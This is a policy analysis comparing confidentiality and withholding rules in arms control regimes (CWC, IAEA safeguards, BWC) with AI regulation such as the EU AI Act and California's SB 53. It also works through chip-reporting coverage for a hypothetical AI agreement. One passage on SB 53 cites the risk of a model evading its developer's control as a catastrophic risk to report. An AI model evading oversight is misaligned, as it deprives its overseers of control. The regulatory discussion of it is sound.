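The Chemical Weapons Convention uses managed access, in which inspectors and the host government negotiate what the team will see. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the procedure. The government learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country's point of entry, and must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival there. It can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether particular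 chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to enter only a set number of buildings, which the inspectors choose.

Suppose inspectors suspect that a hangar holding a secret aircraft also contains nerve agent. The government could cover the aircraft, let the inspectors look around the rest of the hangar, and allow a sample that a laboratory would test only for listed chemicals. The inspectors would get good evidence about the nerve agent without learning what the aircraft's skin is made of.

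A government that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion in another way, for example by lifting part of a cover. It has an express right to protect national security, but it may not use that right to hide a breach. Article 13.3 has no similar requirement, so an exporter that withholds the number of missiles in a delivery does not have to offer a range, a value or a private briefing instead.

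The detailed rules for managed access have had little testing. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a state would be embarrassed if inspectors failed to confirm its accusation. Most of the evidence that checking works comes from other inspections and from the OPCW's questions about declarations. After Syria joined in 2013, for example, OPCW staff found gaps in its declaration and for more than a decade would not accept it as accurate and complete. They could not force the Syrian government to fill the gaps, but other governments knew that the declaration was unreliable.

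### When a secret leaks

The Confidentiality Annex also covers leaks. The OPCW's director-general must open an investigation if a state alleges a breach or if there is sufficient sign of one. If the first review finds a credible case against an employee, the director-general can suspend them or cut off their access to information while the investigation continues. The people and states directly involved receive the full report, and any other member can ask for a version without the confidential details.

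An employee who broke the rules faces disciplinary action, and a former employee can lose financial entitlements. In serious cases the director-general can waive the person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. If a government appears responsible, the director-general can take the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states.

A 20-member Confidentiality Commission, with four people from each of five regions, handles disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it can only recommend a solution, although two states in dispute can agree beforehand to accept a binding decision. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a chemical company whose secret was leaked might see the culprit punished but could not expect compensation from the organisation.

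These remedies are limited, but the Arms Trade Treaty provides none if a government passes on a private report. A cautious ministry therefore has some reason to remove sensitive entries even from a private report. Better protection after filing might persuade it to include more of them.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to confirm that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each signs an agreement modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

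Under the model, a state first reports all the nuclear material the agreement covers, then any changes, such as a shipment to another plant, and the results of regular stocktaking. It also gives the agency design information about its nuclear facilities. If a fuel plant's books list 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, inspectors can count the containers, weigh some of them and measure what is inside. The IAEA (2014) describes this accounting and the field checks on it as the core of safeguards.

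Paragraph 5 of the model agreement requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information. The agency can give specific details to staff who need them and, as far as necessary, to its Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. Otherwise it may not pass the information to any government, so a country worried about its neighbour's uranium normally has to rely on the agency's findings. A state can also ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design information on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the country.

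The International Atomic Energy Agency can publish summaries of the nuclear material it safeguards if its Board of Governors decides to and the states directly concerned agree. In practice, it publishes yearly totals for groups of states with the same type of agreement, along with a statement of its inspectors' conclusions. The public can learn whether the agency found signs that a state had diverted declared material, but not how much plutonium a particular laboratory holds.

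When a government files an arms report privately, the public gets no conclusion like the agency's, because nobody who has checked the figures can tell the public whether they are right. Readers of the agency's statement must trust the inspectors, but those inspectors have seen the evidence.

Confidential information can also become public when a dispute becomes serious. The agency's reports to the Board on Iran have regularly become public, and they have given Iran's stocks of enriched uranium in kilograms, by level of enrichment.

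### Nuclear material in military use

The NPT bans countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, but it allows them some other military uses of nuclear material, such as running a submarine on enriched uranium. Inspectors could learn a great deal about the submarine by examining its reactor, so paragraph 14 of the model agreement sets out a special procedure. The VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, traces the paragraph to Committee 22, which the IAEA's Board set up to work out what NPT safeguards should involve.

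A state that wants to use the procedure must first tell the agency about the activity. It must make clear that the activity does not break any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, such as a condition set by the supplier, and that the material will not go into a nuclear explosive. The state and the agency then agree on when safeguards stop and how the state will report. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards and any exports of that material. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

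Suppose a country puts fuel containing 200 kilograms of uranium-235 into a submarine for 30 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible, so enough for about eight bombs would leave routine safeguards. The agency would know how much had left and when it should return, but it might not know until then whether any was missing, unless the arrangement included other checks.

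Paragraph 14 therefore lets a state withhold information from the verification body itself, which is more serious than hiding a figure from the public. But unlike an exporter relying on Article 13.3, the state must say that it is withholding information and disclose the quantity.

No state had used the procedure when Australia and Brazil asked the agency to negotiate arrangements for their planned submarines, so nobody yet knows how well it works. That will depend largely on the terms of the arrangements. One that let inspectors confirm that a reactor was still sealed would be far more reassuring than one that relied on the state's reports for 30 years.

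Outside the paragraph 14 procedure, a claim of military secrecy does not exempt a site from inspection. In 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea, which refused, saying they were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. The Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea still did not open the sites, and it later built nuclear weapons. But the inspectors had at least been able to use other evidence to show discrepancies in its declaration.

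### Restricted returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its members agreed at a 1986 conference to exchange yearly returns, known as confidence-building measures, and have done so since 1987. The convention's text does not mention these returns, which are due by 15 April. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the convention's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, says the returns cover laboratories and biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publication, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants.

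A government can make its return public or restrict it to other States Parties, which can read it with a password. The Arms Trade Treaty's form offers almost the same choice, but governments choose secrecy there about half as often. The United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript of a meeting in August 2025, records the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, telling delegates that 65% of the returns submitted so far that year were restricted. The usual share is about 60%.

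Part of the difference may come from different defaults for publication. The BWC Implementation Support Unit makes a return public on its *CBM Report Submissions* page only if the state consents, while the Arms Trade Treaty's Secretariat publishes a report unless the state objects. If an official leaves the question unanswered, the biological return presumably stays restricted and the arms report becomes public. The subject matter could also explain some of the difference, since a description of a biological defence laboratory is more sensitive than a list of imported pistols.

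Participation is improving. A record 113 members, about 60%, filed returns in 2024, up from 106 in 2023, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report for organisations that follow the talks. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had filed for that year, and the support unit expected a new record. In 2020, 62 members had never filed, but by August 2025 only 35 had not.

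The public still cannot read most of these returns. When Feakes spoke, 102 had arrived, and about 36 of them, from 19% of the membership, were public. At a similar stage in 2026, the public could read 43% of the Arms Trade Treaty reports due.

Feakes also had some evidence on whether governments read each other's returns, which is hard to find out for private arms reports. The unit polled officials responsible for the convention at a workshop in late 2024, and about 60 replied. Of these, 29% never looked at other countries' returns, 30% hardly ever did, 34% sometimes did and 7% did so regularly. The sample may not be representative, and intelligence analysts may read returns that these officials ignore. But the result is a poor sign for a system in which only governments read the restricted returns. By August 2025, 63 members had no registered user on the website that holds the returns.

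Seventy-seven percent of the officials saw value in discussing the returns collectively. Such discussion might help more than publication alone, because a government would have to expect questions about what it wrote.

Feakes told delegates that the returns are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification, and were not designed to assess compliance. The Soviet Union, for example, filed returns from 1987 while running a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Shearer, Potter and colleagues also list doubts about completeness and accuracy among the system's weaknesses in *BWC confidence-building measures*, along with low participation, restricted access and a lack of analysis.

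A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia tried both in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme. The consultations ended without agreement, and the Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation. Most governments considered the accusation baseless, but the convention had no inspectors to check the laboratories.

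Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are discussing stronger measures, including verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the direction of a draft agreement has broad support, but that Iran and Russia object. The group works by consensus, so either country could block the agreement. The group next meets in December 2026.

### The four regimes compared

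| Question | Arms Trade Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear safeguards (NPT model) | Biological Weapons Convention returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a state withhold information from the public? | Yes, by closing the report or leaving information out | Yes; publishing details about a state normally needs its consent | Yes; even published summaries need the agreement of the states directly concerned | Yes, by restricting the return |
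| From other parties? | Yes, if it is commercially sensitive or concerns national security | It may not withhold required declarations, whatever their classification | Yes; other governments do not normally receive declarations, though the Board can receive details | No express permission, but nobody checks for omissions |
| From a verification body? | No such body exists | It may not withhold required declarations, but may shield unrelated secrets during inspections | Only for non-explosive military use, under paragraph 14 | No such body exists |
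| Must it flag the gap? | No; the tick-box is voluntary | Inspectors know where access was limited, and the state must try to resolve their concern another way | Yes; it must notify the agency and report the quantity and composition of the material | No |
| Who can challenge it? | Another State Party, through consultations; arbitration needs both sides' consent | The OPCW, through questions and inspections; any State Party, by requesting a challenge inspection | The agency and its Board, which can report a state to the Security Council | Any State Party, through consultations or a complaint to the Security Council |

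## What existing AI rules let governments and companies withhold

AI laws have so far placed most reporting duties on companies, which report to a regulator or publish documents on their own websites. Governments owe each other very little information. The laws keep information from the public by excluding an activity, making a report confidential, or letting a company redact what it publishes.

| Rule | How information stays hidden | Who receives it anyway | Must someone disclose the gap? |
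|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Military, defence and national security systems are outside the law | Nobody, under the Act | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3 | National defence is outside the convention, and parties may leave out national security | Nobody, under the convention | No |
| EU AI Act, documents on general-purpose models | Confidential reporting | The European Commission and national authorities | No |
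| EU AI Act, register of police and migration systems | Confidential reporting, with fewer details | The Commission and some national authorities | No |
| California's SB 53, incidents and internal use of models | Confidential reporting | A state agency | No |
| California's SB 53, published safety documents | Redaction | Nobody automatically | Yes |

### Military and security systems outside the EU AI Act

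The EU AI Act sets rules for companies and public bodies that sell or use AI in the European Union. Parliament and the member states amended it in July 2026 but kept its security exclusions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows these exclusions in Article 2(3). The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, and it does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers any type of organisation, so a private contractor that analyses drone footage for an army is exempt, as is the army.

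The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the contractor also sells the same software to a supermarket chain to spot shoplifters, the Act covers that use. The exclusion also refers only to AI systems, not to the general-purpose models that many of them run on. A company that sells a language model across the EU must still give the Commission documents about it, even if one of its customers is a defence ministry.

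National security can be hard to separate from public security, as Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, points out. The Act does not cover an intelligence service's use of facial recognition to find foreign spies, but police who use the same software to find burglars must enter that use in a register. A counter-terrorism unit that does both kinds of work therefore has a reason to describe all of it as national security. Verfassungsblog suggests that other laws or a future court ruling could narrow the exception.

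artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, a copy of the Act's own explanation, justifies the exclusion partly by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. It also points out that defence policy is subject to public international law. That is a fair reason for keeping weapons out of a law that mainly regulates products on a market. But international law has no general requirement for states to report their military AI, and the first treaty on AI leaves national defence out too.

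California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a smaller exclusion. It requires companies to assess "catastrophic risk", but its definition of the term excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. A developer that supplies a model to the US military must still publish its general safety documents, but it need not assess the risks of what the military lawfully does with the model.

### The Council of Europe convention

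The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence". Article 3(2) makes the exclusion for national security optional. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, but a government could choose to apply it to its intelligence services.

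*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a commentary on the international law site Opinio Juris, calls Article 3(2) of the convention a "blanket exemption". That is mostly right, because the article's phrase "related to" is broad and could cover a contractor's work as well as a spy agency's. But the article includes an understanding that the excluded activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The convention requires no report that would let other governments check this.

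Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. The report is therefore closer to the Arms Trade Treaty's initial report, which describes laws and procedures, than to its annual report. A government could meet the duty by explaining how its data protection agency supervises AI, without listing any AI systems or reporting anything about its army.

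The reports may also be hard to compare, since each party chooses how to deal with private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the convention's principles directly to companies, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely mainly on the AI Act. The EU's report on companies will presumably describe the AI Act, which excludes military systems.

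No report is due yet, because the convention is not in force. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify it, including three member states. If they all ratified it by the end of October 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 February 2027, and the first reports would be due by February 2029.

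In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, but the resolution does not require states to report on their own AI systems.

### Why an exclusion goes further than Article 13.3

A government that uses Article 13.3 of the Arms Trade Treaty to leave a missile sale out of its annual report must still assess the risk of the sale, keep a record of the sale and file the report. If the government flags the omission, other governments know they can ask about it.

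None of this applies to an activity outside the law's scope. If an EU country's army starts using an AI system to choose targets, the AI Act doesn't require it to assess the risks, keep documents or register the system. National law or the laws of war may require some of these things, but outsiders would see no gap in a report under the Act that might prompt them to ask about the system. A court could still review whether the system was exclusively military, but only if someone knew about it and brought a case.

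The Arms Trade Treaty excludes weapons that a state moves abroad but still owns. It does cover sales to other countries, whereas the AI exclusions take the whole military field out of scope. This matters less for the AI Act, which mainly regulates the civilian market, than it would for an agreement meant to reassure governments about each other's most dangerous systems.

These rules also largely exclude unfinished models. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Council of Europe convention has a similar exclusion, except for tests that could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company could therefore keep a powerful model in its laboratory for months while the public, and possibly the regulator, learned little about it. SB 53 partly closes this gap by covering a company's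 internal use of its models.

### What the EU's AI Office learns and the public does not

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

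The Act gives three audiences different amounts of information:

| Information about a model | AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor | Companies that build products on it | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | On request | Not required | Not required |
| Architecture and number of parameters | On request | Yes | Not required |
| Training data | Details, on request | Type, origin and preparation | A summary |
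| Test results, if the model has systemic risk | On request | Not required | Not required |
| Serious incidents, if the model has systemic risk | Yes, without undue delay | Not required | Not required |
| That the model has systemic risk | Yes | On a published list | On a published list |

Outsiders can infer a little about training compute from the published list. A model on it probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, though the Commission can also list a model that took less for other reasons. Readers can't tell whether a model took twice that threshold or a hundred times as much. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, so the list may not include much beyond the models' names.

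Many providers will supply more than the Act's minimum if they follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the AI Office a Model Report before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be acceptable. It must include all results from relevant tests, with at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office can ask for more examples. The company also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

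These examples let the regulator judge a test for itself. If a company reports that its model failed to give useful help with a biological weapon, officials can read some of the answers and decide whether they agree. Arms Trade Treaty reports have no equivalent. If a government reports transferring twelve tanks, nobody may ask for the delivery papers.

The public sees much less. Under the code, companies publish a summary of the report only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published.

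Outside researchers may be a better source. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and, where it exists, to a version with the fewest safety restrictions. A company cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless the case is exceptional, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The evaluators' role is similar to that of the importing country's report in the arms trade, but they have no reason to share the company's wish for secrecy. Their weakness is that the company selects them, although it must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications.

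It is too early to know how well the system works. The Commission could not demand information, request access to a model or order a recall until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### How Article 78 protects the reports

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they receive confidential. The protected interests listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* include trade secrets and source code, public and national security, classified information, legal proceedings and the effective implementation of the Act. The article limits what officials can pass on but does not give companies a general right to withhold documents from them, so it works more like the chemical weapons treaty's Confidentiality Annex than like Article 13.3 of the Arms Trade Treaty.

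A company could still try to limit what it hands over, because Article 78 also requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary". A developer might argue that the AI Office can assess a model's risks without its full training code. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article has a structural imbalance that weakens enforcement. The post quotes Article 78 as saying that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words are not in the article, which only lists effective implementation among the interests to protect. Regulators therefore have a less explicit legal safeguard than the post suggests, which if anything strengthens its case for clearer rules on access.

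Authorities must also delete the data once they no longer need it. This reduces the damage from a leak but could make it harder to compare a company's claims over several years. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring providers from outside the EU, including American and Chinese developers, to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative must keep the technical documentation available for ten years after the model goes on sale.

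Article 78 allows but does not require the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in other countries, if an agreement guarantees adequate protection. Two governments could use this to compare what the same developer told each of them.

### The restricted register for police and migration systems

The AI Act creates an EU database of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of it will be public, but if the police, border guards or asylum authorities use a high-risk system, the entry goes into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

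These entries also contain less information. Public bodies that use these systems do not have to enter summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection assessments, which other public bodies must provide. A supplier that has decided its system is not high-risk does not have to enter its reasons. The result is similar to a private arms report that also withholds entries, because the public sees nothing and authorised readers see an incomplete version.

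The gap is less serious for supervising authorities than it would be under the Arms Trade Treaty, because they can ask for the underlying documents. When a police force or migration authority develops the system itself, it keeps the technical documentation on its premises. The supervising authority can see the documentation immediately on request or take a copy, but only through staff with the right security clearance. Nuclear inspectors sometimes read sensitive design information under similar conditions.

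The rules that classify these systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so there is no useful record yet of how police forces use the restricted section.

### California's confidential reports

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as the first US law on frontier AI safety. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. "Large" developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million, have extra duties.

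Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, such as the risk that a model evades the company's control. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, requires a summary every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Only officials who need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The summaries are the state's main way to learn about a model that a company uses but has not released.

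All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from public records requests too, although the state may pass them to the legislature or the federal government.

From 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the developers. Like the proposed combined totals from private arms reports, the summary could still reveal whose information it contains, because few companies train models of this size. If it described one incident in a year when the press had reported a major failure at one company, readers could easily guess which developer was involved. The Office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national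 security, so the summary could give the least detail about the most serious incidents.

California may also stop receiving some of these reports, because the Office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent. Developers could then follow that rule instead, even if it did not require them to report anything to California.

### Redaction under SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and decide whether to release a model. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments and their results. Developers may redact these documents where "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law.

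A developer that redacts something must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen more infectious. It could publish the result without the test questions and add a note saying that it removed them because they would help an attacker.

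| Question | Arms Trade Treaty, Article 13.3 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for withholding | Commercially sensitive or national security information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or another law |
| Is there a test of necessity? | No | Yes |
| Must the author flag the gap? | No | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows |
| Must it give a reason? | No | Yes, with the same limit |
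| Must it keep the missing information? | Export records, for at least ten years | For five years |

SB 53 allows withholding on broader grounds than Article 13.3, but its procedure is much stricter. A company cannot leave out a passage without letting readers know. A company that misleads the public about catastrophic risk may also break the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The law provides for civil penalties and protects whistleblowers, so an employee who knew that a company had redacted an embarrassing test result as a "trade secret" would have somewhere to report it.

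The company still decides what to redact. It does not have to give the state an unredacted copy, and no official reviews the redactions before publication. The duty to keep the original helps mainly if a dispute arises within five years.

A company can also avoid the redaction rules by writing less. The transparency report only has to contain summaries, so a developer could write that its model "did not exceed our threshold for biological risk" and leave out the score, the number of tests and the cases that worried its staff. These omissions would not count as redactions, so the company would not need to explain them. Governments do much the same under the Arms Trade Treaty when they report an item's general category but not its specific model, which the Working Group's minimum does not require.

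An important example is training compute, which determines whether SB 53 applies to a developer but does not have to appear in the transparency report. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the figure or rely on the company. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, because it told California's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending updates to the law's definitions, whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

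## Whether an AI agreement could copy these options

No treaty yet requires governments to report their AI activity to each other every year. If governments negotiated one, they could copy the Arms Trade Treaty's option to file privately and lose little information themselves, although the public might learn almost nothing. Copying the national security exclusion in Article 13.3 would do more harm, because a few countries hold most of the computing power used for AI, and each could leave out the projects that worry the others most.

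### Three questions a report should answer

A report is empty for a particular reader if it cannot answer any of these questions:

1. How much relevant activity is there?
2. Is anything missing?
3. Can anyone check what is missing?

This test is original analysis, not an established standard. Its second question resembles the distinction that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. A complete report can still be false, so the test measures how informative a report is, not whether it is true.

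Suppose a state has 1 million AI chips and uses 400,000 of them for military intelligence.

| What the state does | Reader | How much activity? | Is anything missing? | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the 400,000 without a flag | Everyone | 600,000 chips, which is wrong | Apparently not | No |
| Withholds them with a flag | Everyone | At least 600,000 | Yes | No, but governments can ask |
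| Files a complete report privately | The public | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Files a complete report privately | Other governments | 1 million chips | No | Only against their own intelligence |

By this test, a private report is empty for the public but not for other governments. Two rival powers could therefore read each other's private reports, as China and the Philippines can under the Arms Trade Treaty. Each could hide its military chips from the other only by leaving them out of its report. If an AI agreement offered both options, its largest members would probably use the national security exclusion, which is the more damaging of the two.

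### An invented agreement with 40 states

The share of reports that states file privately is a poor guide to how much information readers lose. Suppose 40 states report their AI chips each year under an agreement. State A has 9 million chips, B has 6 million and C has 3 million, while the other 37 states share 2 million, or about 54,000 each. If only A, B and C filed privately, 7.5% of the reports would be private, but readers would lose the figures for 90% of the chips. The total of 20 million is realistic, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

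Coverage is the share of this compute that a reader can see in the reports:

coverage = sum over all states of (share of compute × reported × fraction disclosed)

"Reported" is 1 if the reader receives the state's report and 0 if not. A private report therefore counts as 0 for the public and 1 for other governments.

| What states do | Share of reports private | Coverage for the public | Coverage for other governments |
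|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve small states file privately | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| A, B, C and nine small states file privately | 30% | 8% | 100% |
| Only A, B and C file privately | 7.5% | 10% | 100% |
| Twelve small states each withhold half their chips | 0% | 98% | 98% |
| A, B and C each withhold 80% of their chips | 0% | 28% | 28% |
| A, B, C and nine small states file privately, and A, B and C also withhold 80% | 30% | 8% | 28% |

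In the fifth row, the three large states disclose a fifth of their 90% of the chips, or 18%, and the small states disclose their full 10%. Because every report is public, a chart of private filing would show complete openness, even though the reports omit 72% of the chips.

If 30% of reports are private, a rate close to the Arms Trade Treaty's, the public could lose 3% or 92% of the information, depending on which states file privately. An AI secretariat should therefore publish the number of private reports and estimate how much of the total information is public, using the best outside estimate of each state's share.

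Even high coverage can mislead, because a small amount of hidden compute may be enough for a dangerous project. Assuming about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, which is plausible for Nvidia's H100, 100,000 chips, or half a percent of the total, would pass 10^26 operations in about a month. That is the threshold in California's SB 53, so an agreement could cover 99.5% of chips and still miss a training run that California would regulate. By contrast, a report that missed half a percent of tank deliveries would rarely mislead anyone about the military balance.

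### What does not carry over from arms transfers

Two governments can report an arms sale, so if one leaves it out, the other's report can fill the gap. When a company trains a model in its own country, only that country's government can report the training run, and if it withholds the information, no other state has a record of the run.

Both the exporting and importing governments can report chip imports. If exporting states report selling 6 million chips to State B, and B reports owning 3.6 million, everyone can see that 2.4 million need explaining. Comparing reports in this way is promising because few companies make advanced chips or the memory and machines they require. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and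 Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend tracking chips through this supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres.

Chip records have limits, however, because a state might make its own chips, buy smuggled ones or resell some without reporting it. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, but it identified the buildings for only 15%, partly because it looked only for large facilities. Outsiders can therefore learn who bought most of the chips, but much less about where they are and almost nothing about how they are used.

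Cloud computing also makes it less clear which state should report. If a company in State B rents chips in State C, both governments might report the training run, or each might leave it to the other. Baker and colleagues raise the related problem that it may be unclear whether to blame the cloud provider, the customer or the host government for a violation. A simple rule would require the state where the chips are located to report them and ask the customer's state to report the training run as well, which would give some training runs a counterpart report.

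Governments also know less about AI than about arms exports, which they license. Many would first have to require AI companies to report to them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, as saying that the US and China would need domestic reporting systems before they could use a planned channel for warning each other of AI accidents. A state without such a system could honestly report no large training runs because it had never asked companies about them.

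The Arms Trade Treaty's timetable would be too slow for an AI agreement, since a training run that started in January 2027 might not appear in a report until the end of May 2028. By then the developer could have released the model and replaced it. A tank can stay in service for decades, so a report of its transfer is still useful 17 months later.

Finally, some facts about AI are hard to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear treaties, whose inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can validate. Researchers have no equally accepted way to show that a model will not cause harm. An agreement would do better to start with chips, which inspectors can count, than with model capabilities.

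### Data centres that do both civilian and classified work

A battle tank is always military, but the same chips can train a translation model one week and analyse intercepted messages the next. The wording of a security exclusion therefore matters, because the exclusion could cover a whole building or only the classified work done inside it.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and spends a tenth of its time on work for an intelligence agency. If the exclusion covers the whole building, the report omits all 100,000 chips, including those that a private company uses to train its next model. A government could then hide almost any developer's work by giving the data centre that developer uses one classified customer.

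An exclusion that covers only the classified work is much better, but it still leaves a sizeable gap. If classified work takes a tenth of the data centre's time, that is about 88 million chip-hours a year, enough for slightly more than 10^26 operations on the assumption above. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. The operator cannot show this if a tenth of the hours go to unexplained classified work.

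Governments can avoid part of the problem by separating military work from commercial work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises states not to put AI facilities next to sensitive equipment such as new military hardware, because inspectors may later need to visit. Separation costs money and shows rivals which sites are military, but it means that protecting a legitimate military secret doesn't also hide a commercial project.

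A state can also disclose that it owns chips without disclosing how it uses them. Baker and colleagues consider ownership much less sensitive, because a full declaration of use would include the trained models and algorithms. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

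### Safeguards, tested on State B

Suppose State B lists 3.6 million of its 6 million chips by company and data centre, and withholds the other 2.4 million for national security. Six safeguards could make its report more informative. The judgements below about what information each safeguard would restore and what drawbacks it would have are original analysis unless a source is cited.

**Mandatory flags.** B would have to mark each gap, as companies must when they redact documents under SB 53. Readers would then know that 3.6 million was a minimum, which answers the second question. The flag would confirm that B has classified AI projects, but readers would already assume that of a state with 6 million chips. For the same reason, a flag with no further detail would add little if A, B and C all ticked the box every year. A flag also would not stop a government from falsely ticking "no".

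**Totals could include withheld items.** B would report a total of 6 million chips, and readers could subtract the chips it disclosed to find that 2.4 million were classified. This answers the first question. It also uses a point from Harack and colleagues, that compute is finite, so the more of it a state accounts for, the less it can be using for anything prohibited. Readers could check the total against chip exporters' figures.

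The drawback is that rivals could see the classified share grow. If it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million in a year, they would know that B was expanding its military programme, and might expand their own. B could reduce the risk by giving a range, such as 2 to 3 million, but a range wide enough to hide a large expansion would be too wide to reassure anyone.

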